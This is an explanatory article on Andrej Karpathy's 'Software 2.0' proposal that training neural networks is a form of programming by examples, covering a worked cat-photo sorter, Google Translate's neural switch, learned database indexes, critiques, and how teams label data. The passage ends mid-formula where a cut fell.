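# Training as programming by examples: the Software 2.0 view of neural networks

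## The 2017 proposal that neural networks are a new kind of software

In a Medium essay in November 2017, Andrej Karpathy, then director of artificial intelligence at Tesla, proposed the name Software 2.0 for programs that consist of the numbers inside a neural network. In older software, which he called Software 1.0, a programmer writes each step in a language such as Python or C++. For Software 2.0, people collect examples of what they want, and an automatic procedure called training adjusts the network's numbers until its outputs come close to the examples. Researchers had trained networks this way for decades. Karpathy proposed that they regard training as a way of writing software, which would need its own programmers and tools.

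The name caught on. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), a textbook on the mathematics of training, gives "software 2.0" as another name for its subject. *Wasted large language models* (2026), which is about the environmental impact of the systems behind chatbots, credits Karpathy with popularising the idea that these systems are software.

### A photograph sorter, written both ways

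Suppose the owner of a phone wants a program to separate photographs of cats from the rest. The phone stores a photograph as a grid of numbers. A colour picture 80 pixels wide and 80 high has 19,200 of them, three per pixel for the amounts of red, green and blue. The program has to turn those numbers into one answer, cat or not cat.

To recognize a cat in a photo, a Software 1.0 programmer would write rules such as "look for two triangles above a round shape" and "check for whiskers." The text of those rules is the source code. A processor cannot run source code directly, so a program called a compiler translates it into a binary, a file of machine instructions that the phone runs. Compiling is routine, but writing the rules is hard because a cat asleep with its back to the camera shows neither ears nor whiskers, and every exception needs another rule.

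A neural network replaces the rules with a great deal of simple arithmetic. Its basic unit takes some input numbers x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, multiplies each by a number of its own, adds up the results, and puts zero in place of any negative total:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

In *Data ex machina*, a December 2017 reply to Karpathy, Vicki Boykis points out that the part inside the brackets is close to the equation for a line from school algebra. Many such units side by side make a layer. Each layer passes its outputs to the next, and the last one produces a score, say between 0 for "not cat" and 1 for "cat". The programmer fixes the architecture beforehand, which means deciding how many layers there are and what connects to what. The adjustable numbers, the w's and b's, are called the weights. They start out random, so the sorter is useless at first.

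To make it useful the programmer needs a dataset, here several thousand photographs, each with a label of "cat" or "not cat". The programmer also needs a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels. A simple choice is the squared difference. If the network gives 0.3 for a photograph whose label is 1, the loss on that photograph is 0.7² = 0.49. A method known as backpropagation then works out, for every weight at once, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and by how much. Training moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

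new weight = old weight − step size × (rate at which the loss changes with that weight)

After one step the score might be 0.31 and the loss 0.476. The computer repeats this step many thousands of times across the whole dataset. The result is a file of numbers that, together with the architecture, sorts photographs without anyone having written a rule about ears.

Engineers arrived at this method in stages, as Collins describes for image recognition in *Software 2.0 by Andrej Karpathy*, a set of notes on a talk Karpathy gave in 2018. In the 1990s, engineers designed by hand the features a program should extract from a picture and trained only the last part, which drew a conclusion from those features. From 2012, they specified only the program's overall structure and let training produce the features too, and the results improved.

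### Programming as a search

Karpathy describes all this as a search through the space of all possible programs. A Software 1.0 programmer specifies one point in that space by writing the program line by line. A Software 2.0 programmer sets a goal for the program's behaviour, such as matching a dataset or winning at the board game Go, and writes a "rough skeleton" of the code, the architecture. The skeleton limits the search to programs that differ only in their weights, and optimization (training, in the sorter's case) searches these for one that works.

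Narrowing the search makes it feasible. Full Stack Deep Learning's *Andrej Karpathy (Tesla)* (2019), the notes of a course for engineers, describes the skeleton as restricting the search to a *continuous* part of program space. Adding a thousandth to one weight shifts the score for a photograph slightly, so it is possible to calculate which changes would improve the network instead of guessing at values for millions of weights. Ordinary code lacks this property, since deleting one character from a C++ file will probably stop it from compiling rather than make it work slightly less well.

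*The road to Software 2.0*, an article from the technical publisher O'Reilly, sums up the proposal as a way to "program by example". The phrase also covers a rather different approach, used by AutoPandas, a research tool the article mentions. AutoPandas takes example inputs with the desired outputs and generates ordinary code that produces those outputs. A person can read that code, whereas Karpathy's version of programming by examples produces weights.

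### What corresponds to what

In the essay's current text, Karpathy explicitly compares training a neural network to compiling code. The software developer Simon Willison (2022) quotes the passage on his weblog.

| Software 1.0 | Software 2.0 | In the photograph sorter |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | The dataset and the architecture | The labelled photographs and the layout of the layers |
| Compiling | Training | The repeated adjustment of the weights |
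| Binary | The final network, its weights filled in | The file of numbers on the phone |

He adds that architectures and training systems were becoming standardized and widely available, so most of the active development work consists of "curating, growing, massaging and cleaning" the dataset. In his account, 2.0 programmers label and extend the data, while a smaller number of 1.0 programmers maintain the training code and labelling tools.

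The table has no row for the loss. The current essay mentions it only as the "evaluation criterion", which it treats as given. But somebody has to choose the loss, and changing it changes the program, so it looks like a change to the source code. Suppose the phone's owner would much rather see a few dogs among the cats than lose a picture of the cat. With the same photographs and the same architecture, a loss that counts each missed cat ten times will produce a sorter that puts more of the doubtful pictures in with the cats. *Wasted large language models*, which otherwise follows Karpathy, divides the ingredients differently, into training data and an algorithm that specifies how to optimize the weights for the task.

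Karpathy has since put the objective first. In a November 2025 post, which Willison (2025) quotes, he writes that people now make programs "by specifying objectives", such as classification accuracy or reward functions (rules that score an attempt), and that gradient descent, which lowers the loss step by step, searches for a network that does well against them. He doesn't mention a dataset in that passage and focuses on verifiability, meaning whether an automatic process can score each attempt at a task.

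Copies of the 2017 essay differ. In the copy that Boykis quotes, people "specify some constraints" on the program's behaviour, such as a dataset, and the computer searches for a program that "satisfies the constraints". *Some of my notes from Andrej Karpathy's Article on Medium here* (2021), a reader's summary, draws on a copy that has a goal instead of constraints and adds the code skeleton. "Goal" fits the practice better because a program either satisfies a constraint or breaks it, whereas training only lowers a loss, and a network can reach a low loss while still getting some of its training examples wrong.

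The copies also differ on how directly the data acts on the program. In one, each labelled example "literally" programs the final system. In the looser wording that O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2017) quoted on 13 November 2017, within days of publication, the programmers of tomorrow prepare data that "feeds neural networks". Karpathy is more cautious still in the abstract for his 2018 talk, reproduced in Tenstorrent's *Andrej Karpathy on Building the Software 2.0 Stack*, where datasets "indirectly influence the code". Variations between copies and a talk abstract are not good evidence that Karpathy changed his mind, but they leave open whether an example is an instruction or just an influence. This matters a good deal when someone tries to repair a network by adding examples.

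Karpathy writes that Software 2.0 "is written in neural network weights", which makes the weights the code and the optimizer its author. In the analogy with compiling, the weights are instead the binary and the optimizer is the compiler, though a compiler has to preserve the meaning of its source and training comes with no such guarantee. The difference affects how much it matters that people can't read the weights. Programmers seldom read binaries and don't mind, because they have the source. Unreadable weights are therefore no great loss if they are a binary and someone can read the dataset, but they are a serious defect if they are the code.

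Some engineers now take the compiler analogy literally. *Compile by Training* (2026) describes a system that compiles a specification written in ordinary language into a small network that carries it out. A separate model, the teacher, writes the training examples. Training starts once the first batch of examples is ready and waits only if it has used all the examples written so far. The whole build takes tens of seconds. The user no longer writes the dataset. The source code, if the term still applies, is the English specification, and the examples are an intermediate product that the user never needs to look at.

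### The benefits Karpathy claimed

Karpathy's list of advantages mostly concerns how networks run.

- The operations are uniform. A network consists largely of two of them, matrix multiplication (the multiplying and adding described above, in bulk) and the replacement of negative numbers by zero. Ordinary software draws on a much larger and more varied set of instructions. Chip designers can therefore build hardware that fits networks closely.
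- Running time is constant. Each pass through the network takes the same amount of arithmetic whatever the input, and there is no unusual path through the code on which the program might get stuck in a loop.
- Memory use is constant, because the program does not request more as it goes along.
- The program is portable. A sequence of matrix multiplications is easier to run on a different machine than a conventional binary is.
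- Resizing is easy. Karpathy's example is to remove half of a network's channels, the parallel strands within its layers, and retrain: the program runs twice as fast and works a bit worse. With more data or computing power, the programmer adds channels instead.
- Modules can train jointly. If one network passes its output to another, backpropagation can run through both, so that each adapts to the other. Separate pieces of ordinary software stay as their authors left them.
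- The results are better. For tasks with images, video, sound and speech, at the least, Karpathy held that a network was better code than anything a person could write.

The first four follow from what a network is. They would also hold for the photograph sorter with its random starting weights, so they are reasons to like the format but don't show whether training yields a good program. Constant running time applies only to a single pass. A language model that writes its answer piece by piece makes one pass for each piece, so a longer answer takes longer.

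Practitioners reported the same attractions. Ratner, Hancock and Ré (2018), in *The Role of Massively Multi-Task and Weak Supervision in Software 2.0*, drew on their work at Stanford with large organizations and listed accuracy, uniform deployment, and predictable running time and memory among the reasons for the shift. They compared matrix multiplication to the Java virtual machine, the layer of software that lets one program run on many kinds of computer. They added that all of these benefits depend on large labelled datasets, which they called "often prohibitively expensive". They had an interest in making this point because they were building Snorkel, a tool to make labelling cheaper, but the point is hard to dispute for the networks of that period.

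Karpathy's argument therefore depends on the claim that networks produce better results than handwritten code. If they were worse at recognising speech, their steady memory use would not be reason enough to adopt them. He supported the claim by listing fields where networks had replaced handwritten systems: image and speech recognition, speech synthesis, machine translation, and games such as Go.

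### The limits he conceded

The essay's list of drawbacks is shorter. Karpathy wrote that the optimized network works well, but it is very hard to tell how. He expected developers to have to choose between a 90 percent accurate model they understand and a 99 percent accurate one they don't. Giacaglia repeats these figures in *Software 2.0*, a chapter of a popular book on deep learning. The figures illustrate a trade-off that neither author measured.

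The programs can also fail in "unintuitive and embarrassing ways", or fail silently. Karpathy's example of silent failure is a network that picks up a bias from its training data. If nearly all the cat photographs in the dataset were taken indoors, the sorter may rely on sofas to identify cats. No error message appears, and the dataset may be too large for anyone to notice the pattern by looking through it.

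Karpathy's last item was adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly, often too slightly for a person to see, to change the network's answer. For example, adding a faint, carefully calculated speckle to a photograph of a cat can make the network classify it as "not cat". He offered this as a sign of how unfamiliar the new kind of program still was.

### First replies

Pete Warden's companion post, *Deep Learning is Eating Software*, appeared within days of Karpathy's essay and went further. Warden worked at Google and said he saw teams there replacing explicit logic with trained networks every day. He wrote that the developer "has to become a teacher", choosing training data and analysing results, and he thought a single model would be easier to maintain than the tangle of modules it replaced. He predicted that within ten years, by November 2027, most software jobs would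 not involve programming.

Boykis objected that the essay left out human judgment. She counted six steps in building a network (collecting data, cleaning it, selecting features, designing the network, training, and evaluation) and argued that a computer can take over only the design and the training. She also asked what happens when nobody understands why a network fails to recognize a red traffic light.

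Her count is less damaging than it looks, because Karpathy agrees that people do the work on the data. He calls that work programming, while she calls it the part that programming by examples cannot replace. Ratner and colleagues, writing a year later, also thought networks had made one step, feature selection, obsolete. Her question about the traffic light is the stronger objection, and Karpathy's only answer in the essay is to admit that networks are hard to understand.

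Also in 2017, Dogan Ulus criticized the proposal for repeating an old mistake, the search for one uniform solution to everything. He compared it to the attempt in the early twentieth century to base all of mathematics on logic, which ended when Kurt Gödel proved that it could not succeed. He concluded that engineers should design networks to work alongside other kinds of program. His criticism applies better to Warden than to Karpathy, who limited his claim to "a large portion of real-world problems" and still saw a role for 1.0 programmers.

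### Four claims in dispute

The proposal claims that collecting examples takes less work than writing the program. O'Reilly's *What machine learning means for software development* reports a figure from Jeff Dean of Google that 500 lines of code for TensorFlow, Google's library for building networks, had replaced 500,000 lines in Google Translate. The article calls lines of code a questionable metric. It is especially questionable here because the count omits the translated sentences that the network trained on, which Karpathy considers source code.

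One promised benefit of trained networks is that they are easier to maintain than hand-written code. When the world changes, the developer adds new examples and retrains the network instead of searching through old code for what to rewrite.

One of two criticisms of this proposal is that the finished program is a large set of numbers, which a developer cannot inspect for faults the way they would inspect source code. Karpathy conceded most of this in 2017.

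The other criticism is that nothing specifies the program's behaviour on inputs unlike the examples, and the essay offers much less in reply to this. Giacaglia describes how Makoto Koike, an automotive engineer in Japan, trained a network on 7,000 photographs of cucumbers to help his parents sort their crop. Its accuracy was above 95 percent on test images but fell to about 70 percent in real use. Koike suspected overfitting, in which a network matches its training examples and little else. If that were the only problem, though, the network should have done badly on the test images too, provided he had kept them out of the training. A more likely explanation is that the cucumbers looked different at the sorting machine than in his photographs, because of the light, the angle or something else he had not thought to vary.

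## Deciding whether to program a task by examples

Sorting Koike's cucumbers was a reasonable task to train a network on. People who grade vegetables by eye can sort a crate into labelled piles, but they would struggle to write rules for length, curvature and colour that capture what they see. In 2017 Karpathy proposed choosing between the two kinds of software by comparing how hard it is to collect examples and to write the rules. He wrote that for a large portion of real-world problems, it is much easier to collect the data, or more generally to identify the desired behaviour, than to write the program.

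O'Reilly called this optimistic and tried it on several tasks. Players have recorded games of chess and Go for well over a century, while a program that plays either game well is very hard to write by hand, so training is clearly the better choice. For face recognition, nobody knew how to write the program, and nobody had the pictures to train one until Flickr, Facebook and Google had collected billions of them, many already tagged. A billing program can be written from a few business rules, and it is hard to imagine what dataset one would collect instead. Correct invoices would most likely come from an existing billing program, whose rules somebody has already written.

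### From examples to practice

Karpathy's phrase "identify the behaviour" covers more than owning a dataset. A person who cannot play Go can still check who won, and a machine that can check who won can learn from games that it plays against itself. Karpathy, in *Verifiability*, his post of November 2025, made this kind of checking the main test. Someone in the 1980s who wanted to know which jobs computers would take over, he argues, should have asked whether the work followed a fixed procedure that a person could specify, as typing and bookkeeping did. For trained networks he would ask whether a machine can practise the task. That takes an environment with three properties:

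- It is resettable, so that the machine can start a new attempt.
- It is efficient, so that the machine can make a great many attempts.
- It is rewardable, meaning that some automatic process can score each attempt.

He restated the same test in 2026, replacing the 2025 post's term "Software 2.0" with "language models" and "reinforcement learning" (training by trial and reward).

A network may still learn a task that fails the test. It may pick the task up as a by-product of training on other things, which Karpathy describes with "fingers crossed", or learn it by imitation, which he ranks among the "weaker means". A dataset of letters written by good clerks is material for imitation, whereas the 2017 essay treated that kind of dataset as the source code. The two tests give the same result for the photograph sorter, since every labelled photograph is also an automatic check. They differ where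 a task has many acceptable answers, because a letter can be excellent without resembling the one in the dataset.

The newer test also relies heavily on the scorer. Karpathy's list of verifiable things includes the time people spend watching videos. A computer can count those minutes perfectly, and a company can train a network to increase them, but viewers may not be glad of the result. O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI* adds that verification could be harder than training the models.

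### What a team can ask first

The two tests translate into questions that a team can answer before it labels a single example.

- Can anybody write the rule down? If the finance department has already written it, a programmer should type it in.
- Do the examples exist yet? One reader replied to Warden that for the problem at hand, "We won't even begin to collect it until after we go live." A team in that position can launch with a crude handwritten program and record what passes through it.
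- Can a program score an attempt, and does a higher score mean a better result? A person can look at fifty outputs and rank them by quality, then see whether the automatic score ranks them the same way. This takes an afternoon and might save months.
- What does an attempt cost, and can the machine start over? A Go program can play thousands of games overnight. A program that sets prices in a shop gets one attempt a day, and it can't give yesterday's customers their money back.
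- How quickly do the right answers change? In a talk that High Scalability's *Jeff Dean on Large-Scale Deep Learning at Google* wrote up, Dean contrasted speech, where the sounds people make hardly change, with web search, where queries and documents change all the time and a model soon goes stale.
- What happens after a wrong answer? Somebody who scrolls through cat pictures spots a stray dog immediately. A customer who gets an invoice that is slightly too low may never mention it.

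An engineer in an online discussion of a 2025 talk by Karpathy gave a shorter rule, that networks spread only where a formal specification is impossible and data is abundant (summarised in Trencseni 2025, *Karpathy*). This rule covers the first two questions. The other four concern what happens once the data is available, and a project can fail on any of them.

### Google Translate changes over

The best-known conversion took place at Google in September 2016. Google Translate had used phrase-based translation for ten years, which cuts a sentence into words and phrases and translates them largely independently. Google replaced this with one neural network that reads the whole sentence and then produces the translation word by word. Le and Schuster (2016) announced the change in *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale*, starting with Chinese to English, which accounted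 for about 18 million translations a day. They listed needing fewer engineering design choices as an advantage of the neural approach.

Google's old system also learned from examples, rather than following handwritten grammar rules. It learned which words correspond by going through millions of existing translations, such as United Nations documents, as Scientific American's *Deep Learning Boosts Google Translate Tool* explains. The new system learned more of the job from examples. The switch is good evidence that a network can replace a complicated pipeline of separate parts, but weaker evidence that examples take less work than rules, because Google had already been gathering the examples for a decade.

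Google measured the gain with human judges. Its researchers took sentences from Wikipedia and news sites and obtained three translations of each, from the old system, the new one and a human translator. Bilingual raters scored them side by side without knowing which was which, from 0 for complete nonsense to 6 for a perfect translation. Le and Schuster reported that the network "reduces translation errors by more than 55%-85%" on several major language pairs. The technical report that Wu, Schuster and colleagues published on the same day gives the average ratings:

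| Languages | Old system | Network | Human translator | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 4.885 | 5.428 | 5.504 | 87% |
| English to French | 4.932 | 5.295 | 5.496 | 64% |
| English to Chinese | 4.035 | 4.594 | 4.987 | 58% |
| Spanish to English | 4.872 | 5.187 | 5.372 | 63% |
| French to English | 5.046 | 5.343 | 5.404 | 83% |
| Chinese to English | 3.694 | 4.263 | 4.636 | 60% |

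The last column is where the headline comes from, and it is not a count of errors. For each pair it divides the network's improvement by the distance between the old system and the human translator:

share of the gap closed = (network − old system) / (human − old system)

Dean (2022), in *Systems and Machine Learning*, describes the result more accurately, as closing 58 to 87 percent of the gap to human quality. The wording matters because the percentage depends on how large the gap was to begin with. French to English closed 83 percent of the gap with a rise of only 0.3 rating points, because the old system was already close to the human translator. Chinese to English rose by nearly 0.6 points but closed only 60 percent of its gap.

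The network still beat the old system for all six language pairs in a blind comparison, but Google's researchers cautioned that the test sentences were simple and well crafted. Le and Schuster also listed mistakes that a human translator would never make, such as dropping words and mistranslating proper names.

Another experiment in the technical report bears on Karpathy's 2025 test. Translation met the test's three conditions for practice, because the task was resettable, could be attempted many times and could be scored automatically. One automatic score, BLEU, counts how many short runs of words a translation shares with a human reference. After ordinary training on English to French, Google's team trained the network further by reinforcement learning, with a reward closely related to BLEU. This practice raised the BLEU score from 40.35 to 41.16 but did not improve the translations, which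 human raters scored at 4.46 before and 4.44 after. The gain that users noticed had come from the ordinary training, in which the network imitated human translators.

### The 500 lines

VentureBeat's *Google's most bad-ass engineer Jeff Dean to speak at VB Summit* reports that the project took nine months and roughly matched the improvement of the previous decade. The nine months do not include the research that made the project possible. According to a Google presentation at IWSLT (2017), a conference on spoken-language translation, the company's 2014 network already translated well in a public test but took very long to train and broke down on long sentences. A technique called attention later fixed the problem with long sentences by giving the network access to every word of the input. The technical report lists 31 authors. None of these accounts gives the hours spent on the old system,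 so they can't be used to calculate how much labour the change saved.

People instead repeat the claim that 500 lines of code replaced 500,000. O'Reilly attributes it to Dean without saying where he said it. The claim appeared earlier in a newsletter of 9 October 2017 by Jack Clark, who wrote about AI research. *Google shrinks language translation code from 500,000 to 500 lines with AI* (Clark, 2017) attributes it to a recent talk by Dean, as reported by Paige Bailey, who was in the audience. The claim cannot be traced past her report. Dean very probably said it, since two publications attribute it to him, but the figure is second-hand and suspiciously round, and neither publication explains which lines he counted.

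Clark noted that the comparison leaves out Google's supporting infrastructure, which contains billions of lines of code that the new system probably relies on. The 500 lines use TensorFlow for training, and programmers had to write that library too. A fair comparison would either count TensorFlow's code or exclude any shared code that the old system used.

The data is missing as well. The team tested its network on a public English–French collection of about 36 million sentence pairs. According to the technical report, Google's own collections were a hundred to a thousand times larger for a given language pair. If examples are the source code, as Karpathy proposed, Google Translate's source code grew enormously when Google adopted the network, or at best stayed the same size.

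The line count also leaves out the computing required. Training one English–French model took about six days on 96 graphics processors. Running it for the public was harder still, and Le and Schuster credit Google's custom chips, called Tensor Processing Units, with making the translations fast enough. In *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture*, Dean (2019) recalls that a speech recognition network that made noticeably fewer mistakes than its predecessor prompted Google to build them. A rough calculation showed that serving the network on ordinary processors would mean doubling the number of computers in Google's data centres, on the bold but plausible assumption that better recognition would attract much more use. The first of the new chips ran 15 to 30 times faster than the processors of its day. A company that couldn't develop its own chips would have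 faced a different decision about whether to adopt the 500-line translation program.

The conversion supports a narrower claim than the slogan. Google got a better product and a much smaller program for its translation engineers to maintain, but it needed a large dataset, most of which it already had, and computing that few others could afford in 2016.

### Learned database indexes

Karpathy's essay includes a stranger example, in which a model replaces ordinary software that already works perfectly. The example comes from *The Case for Learned Index Structures*, by Tim Kraska, Alex Beutel, Ed Chi, Jeff Dean and Neoklis Polyzotis. They released the paper in December 2017, a month after the essay first appeared, so Karpathy must have added the example later.

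An index tells a database where to find a record. Suppose a shop stores a million orders, sorted by order number. The usual index is a B-tree, a hierarchy of signposts: the top one directs the search to a range of order numbers, the next to a smaller range within it, and so on until the search arrives at a small block of records. Kraska and colleagues observed that this amounts to predicting a position from a key. If F(key) is the fraction of stored keys that are no greater than the one wanted, and N is the number of records, then

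position ≈ F(key) × N

A B-tree works for any pattern of keys but doesn't take advantage of the pattern. If the shop numbers its orders consecutively from 5,000,001, the position is the order number minus 5,000,000, and one subtraction can replace the tree. Real order numbers have gaps where customers cancelled, so a model that fits a straight line to them will be slightly off. The program that builds the index runs the model on every stored key and records the largest error, say 200 places in either direction. To find an order, the database computes the predicted position and searches only the 401 places around it. Searching those places by repeated halving takes at most 9 comparisons, compared with 20 for the full million.

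This arrangement avoids the worst difficulty of programming by examples, because the training data contains every key in the database. The builder can therefore check the model on every record that anyone will successfully look up, and the short search corrects any errors. A wrong prediction delays the lookup by only a few billionths of a second, and mistakes matter this little in very few tasks.

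Kraska and colleagues' first attempt failed. They trained a small network in TensorFlow on 200 million web server records, and one prediction took about 80,000 nanoseconds, while a B-tree needed about 300 for the entire lookup. TensorFlow was built for large models and added too much overhead to a small one, and a single network also had trouble being precise to the last few places. The researchers then generated fast C++ code from the trained models and arranged the models in two stages. The top model makes a rough guess and uses it to pick one of many thousands of small models, each covering a short stretch of the keys. Simple straight lines performed best in the second stage, so the fast index kept little of the neural network.

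Karpathy cited the method as up to 70 percent faster than cache-optimized B-trees, with about a tenth of the memory. The 70 percent figure is the best case, and the experiments only read data. O'Reilly pointed out soon afterwards that the method could not search several fields at once, assumed that the database seldom changed, and took longer to retrain than a traditional index took to rebuild. Inserting a record shifts the position of every record after it, which makes both the model and its recorded error inaccurate.

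Later benchmarks largely confirmed the original result within those limits. In *Benchmarking Learned Indexes* (2020), Ryan Marcus and colleagues compared three learned designs with well-tuned conventional ones on four real datasets and found that the learned ones could win when the data was in memory and did not change. Kraska co-wrote that paper, so it was not an independent check. In *Are Updatable Learned Indexes Ready?* (2022), a separate group, Chaichon Wongkham and colleagues, tested newer designs that allow the data to change. On ten real datasets, the learned designs did well where the keys followed a smooth pattern, but conventional indexes remained competitive where the pattern was irregular and the database wrote a lot of new data.

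In 2020, Google engineers, again with Kraska, reported that a learned index sped up reads in Bigtable, one of the company's large storage systems. Bigtable suits the method because its data files never change once written. PostgreSQL and MySQL, two common open-source databases, still build a B-tree by default.

Learned indexes are little evidence about programmer productivity, because a programmer can already get a B-tree with a single command. They support the separate claim that a program fitted to data can run better than a general one written by hand, at least when the data doesn't change.

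### Essential complexity and business rules

Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher who helped found Google's deep learning team, argues in *Reducing Essential Complexity* that training saves real work. He starts from "No Silver Bullet", a 1986 essay in which the computer scientist Fred Brooks divided the difficulty of software into two parts. Accidental complexity comes from the tools, so a better programming language reduces it. Essential complexity comes from working out what the program should do and how, and a better language doesn't remove it. Ng compares this to writing, where text editors improved on typewriters but didn't make it any easier to think of what to say.

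Brooks argued that most advances in programming had reduced only its accidental complexity. Ng thinks deep learning reduces its essential complexity too, and he writes that learning has "completely changed what we design". Engineers building a vision system used to design a chain of steps, including feature extractors and geometric transformations, before writing any code. Now they collect data and train a network, and no longer have to design those steps.

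For vision this seems right, and the history of image recognition since 2012 supports it. But Ng also lists the work that remains, which includes deciding which problem to solve and designing every step from acquiring the data to putting the model into service. That work is also essential complexity by Brooks's definition. Some of it is new, because a team that writes its program by hand does not need to decide which photographs are representative. Ng hoped that reusable models and better tools for managing data would reduce this complexity, but said he did not know what the key ideas would be.

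Brooks's essay also provides the basis for a reply. He observed that much of the complexity in software is arbitrary, imposed by the human institutions the program has to conform to. A tax rate is 19 percent because a parliament voted for it, and an airline refunds tickets up to 24 hours after purchase because its lawyers agreed to that. Such rules have no hidden regularity for training to discover, and a network trained on past refunds would only approximate the 24-hour limit that the contract states exactly. If the airline changes the limit to 48 hours, a programmer can edit one number, but the dataset of past refunds no longer matches the rule.

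Much of the world's software consists of rules like these and has stayed in ordinary code. A year after the article that weighed billing against chess, O'Reilly found "only small steps" towards Software 2.0, mostly because companies did not know how to train models or build the systems that supply them with data. Trencseni, who manages a data science team, wrote in July 2025 that the Linux kernel, the Chrome browser, Microsoft Word and even expensive video games still ran on handwritten logic. Networks were confined, he wrote, to areas such as speech recognition, photo filters and self-driving cars, where Tesla had replaced much of its driving code. His own team mostly used older and smaller statistical methods, because most companies lack the large custom datasets that a network needs. He has also never seen an application that rearranges its own menus to suit its users, although software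 firms have vast amounts of data on which buttons people press.

These are one manager's observations, and the missing menus are weak evidence, since users may dislike buttons that move. The kernel and the browser are stronger evidence. Google, which makes Chrome, had the engineers, the data and the chips, yet Chrome was still a conventional program when Trencseni wrote, nearly eight years after the essay.

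In the online discussion that Trencseni summarises, Karpathy explained that his version numbers refer to categories of software, not levels of quality, and that the different kinds will coexist.

### Trained models that write ordinary code

Ordinary code survived, but at some companies people stopped writing most of it. Trencseni cites a statement Google made about nine months before his article, that AI had generated 25 percent of its code. Decrypt reported in "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet..." that by October 2026 AI wrote most of Google's production code, though about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Karpathy described the effect on his own work in a June 2026 post about Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, quoted in Willison (2026). He wrote that working software "increasingly comes out on a tap" and that he wanted more and more of it, such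 as dashboards, larger test suites and single-use programs.

All of those are Software 1.0. The model that writes them consists of trained weights, so in a sense Software 2.0 has succeeded as Karpathy foresaw. But his 2017 essay was about replacing code with datasets, task by task, whereas now one very large trained program writes Python or C++ for thousands of tasks that never had a dataset of their own. Sheldrake and Scheffler (2026), in *The Biomimetic Architecture of Software 4.0*, similarly say that programmers delegated the writing of explicit logic to language models rather than replacing it with learned weights. They are promoting their own programming language as the next stage, but this part of their account does not depend on it. They also report that Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software with its models, contains more than 519,000 lines of ordinary code, about as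 many as Google Translate had supposedly got rid of.

Karpathy's 2025 test explains rather well why coding was automated so early. A computer can run a program, check it against tests, discard it and try again, thousands of times an hour. Code is therefore resettable, efficient and rewardable, so model makers could let their networks practise on it. Users can also run the tests themselves, which makes delegating the work tolerable.

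The change also affects Karpathy's 2017 test, which compares the effort of collecting examples with the effort of writing the program, because writing the program now takes much less effort. A team that might have gathered 10,000 labelled forms in 2018, because nobody had the patience to write rules for every layout, may now find it easier to have a model write the code in an afternoon. People can also read that code. Training a network on one's own examples still makes sense where no one can state the rule, as with the cucumbers, although for many such tasks a team can now try a ready-made general model before collecting any examples.

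Warden predicted that by November 2027 most software jobs would not involve programming. He expected this because teams would replace whole stacks of code with a trained model. The examples he could name in public were search ranking, the energy use of data centres, translation and Go. The first three came from a company with an exceptional amount of data, and Go is a game with perfect scoring. The first reader to comment on his post objected that most lines of code are written for small and very specific projects, where nobody is in a position to teach a model. The reader was right to doubt the mechanism, since software jobs did not turn into dataset curation.

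Whether the forecast comes true depends on what counts as programming. If programming means typing code, the forecast could be close to correct at the companies that have gone furthest in using models to write it. If it includes deciding what the code should do, directing the model that writes it and judging the result, Google's 88 percent suggests that most software jobs there still involve programming, less than a year before the forecast's deadline. Warden meant something closer to typing code, since he contrasted programming with teaching by examples. He also expected motivated users without a programmer's training to build much more of their software directly, by supplying examples of what they wanted. Many now build it, but mostly by describing it in English.

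## Writing the examples and the loss, and training on them

A team that has chosen to train a network first decides on its input and output. For the photograph sorter, these are an 80-by-80 picture and a single score. These choices limit what the program can do. At that size, a cat at the far end of a garden may cover six pixels, and training can't recover the detail lost when the picture was shrunk. A single score also can't indicate that a picture is too dark to judge.

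### Collecting and labelling the examples

The team then collects pictures like those the program will be used on. Whole albums from phone owners, including blurred shots, are better for this than cat pictures from the web. People who post a picture of their cat tend to put the cat in the middle, so a training set made from such pictures may contain no cats in corners.

An existing program can sometimes supply the labels, even if it is slow or approximate. Renda, Ding and Carbin (2021), in *Programming with Neural Surrogates of Programs*, worked with llvm-mca, a simulator of about 10,000 lines of code that predicts how many clock cycles a processor will take to run a short block of instructions. They trained a network to reproduce the simulator's predictions, which took only computing time. They then fine-tuned the network, training it further on timings from a real chip. Its error fell to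 as little as half the simulator's. Starting with the simulator's predictions helped when they used few real timings, but with the whole collection, a network trained from scratch did just as well.

Altered copies can enlarge a small set of examples. A mirrored photo of a cat still shows a cat, so each photo can yield two examples. Renda and colleagues recommend adding such copies whenever a change to the input should not change the answer but the architecture does not guarantee that the answer will stay the same.

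The team also has to write down what counts as a cat. The albums will contain a lion at the zoo, a cartoon, a china ornament and a tail disappearing behind a curtain. The rule "Label it a cat if the owner would look for it under cats" is clear about the tail but not about the lion, so the team adds a rule about lions. These instructions to the labellers are often the only description in words of what the program should do.

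To find out whether the rules work, two people label the same 1,000 pictures independently. Suppose they agree on 94 percent. That sounds high, but if each of them marks a tenth of the pictures as cats, two people labelling at random in those proportions would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.67

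A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If kappa is low, the rules probably have a gap, so the team amends them and relabels the affected pictures. A third person can decide any remaining disagreements.

The team could also keep every vote, in which case the choice of loss determines the best score for a disputed picture, even if the programmer never thought about such pictures. If three out of five labellers call a picture a cat, the average squared difference between score and label is lowest at a score of 0.6, the mean of the votes, while the average absolute difference is lowest at 1, the majority's answer.

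In his 2017 essay, Karpathy imagined editing tools for this work. One would fill in labels with the network's predictions for a person to correct. This would save a lot of clicking, but tired labellers may accept whatever is already filled in. Another tool would suggest which pictures to label next, based on how uncertain the network's predictions were for them. Its weakness is subtler, and can be shown with a very small network.

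Before training, the team sets some examples aside from the training set, commonly as a validation set for comparing versions along the way and a test set that nobody uses until the end. If a phone took a burst of twelve nearly identical shots, all twelve belong in the same set. Otherwise the network's score will be inflated by pictures almost identical to ones it trained on. Keeping all of an owner's pictures in one set is safer than assigning each picture separately.

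### Choosing a loss and an architecture

Training lowers the average loss over the training examples:

L(w) = (1/N) × [ℓ(f(x₁; w), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(x_N; w), y_N)]

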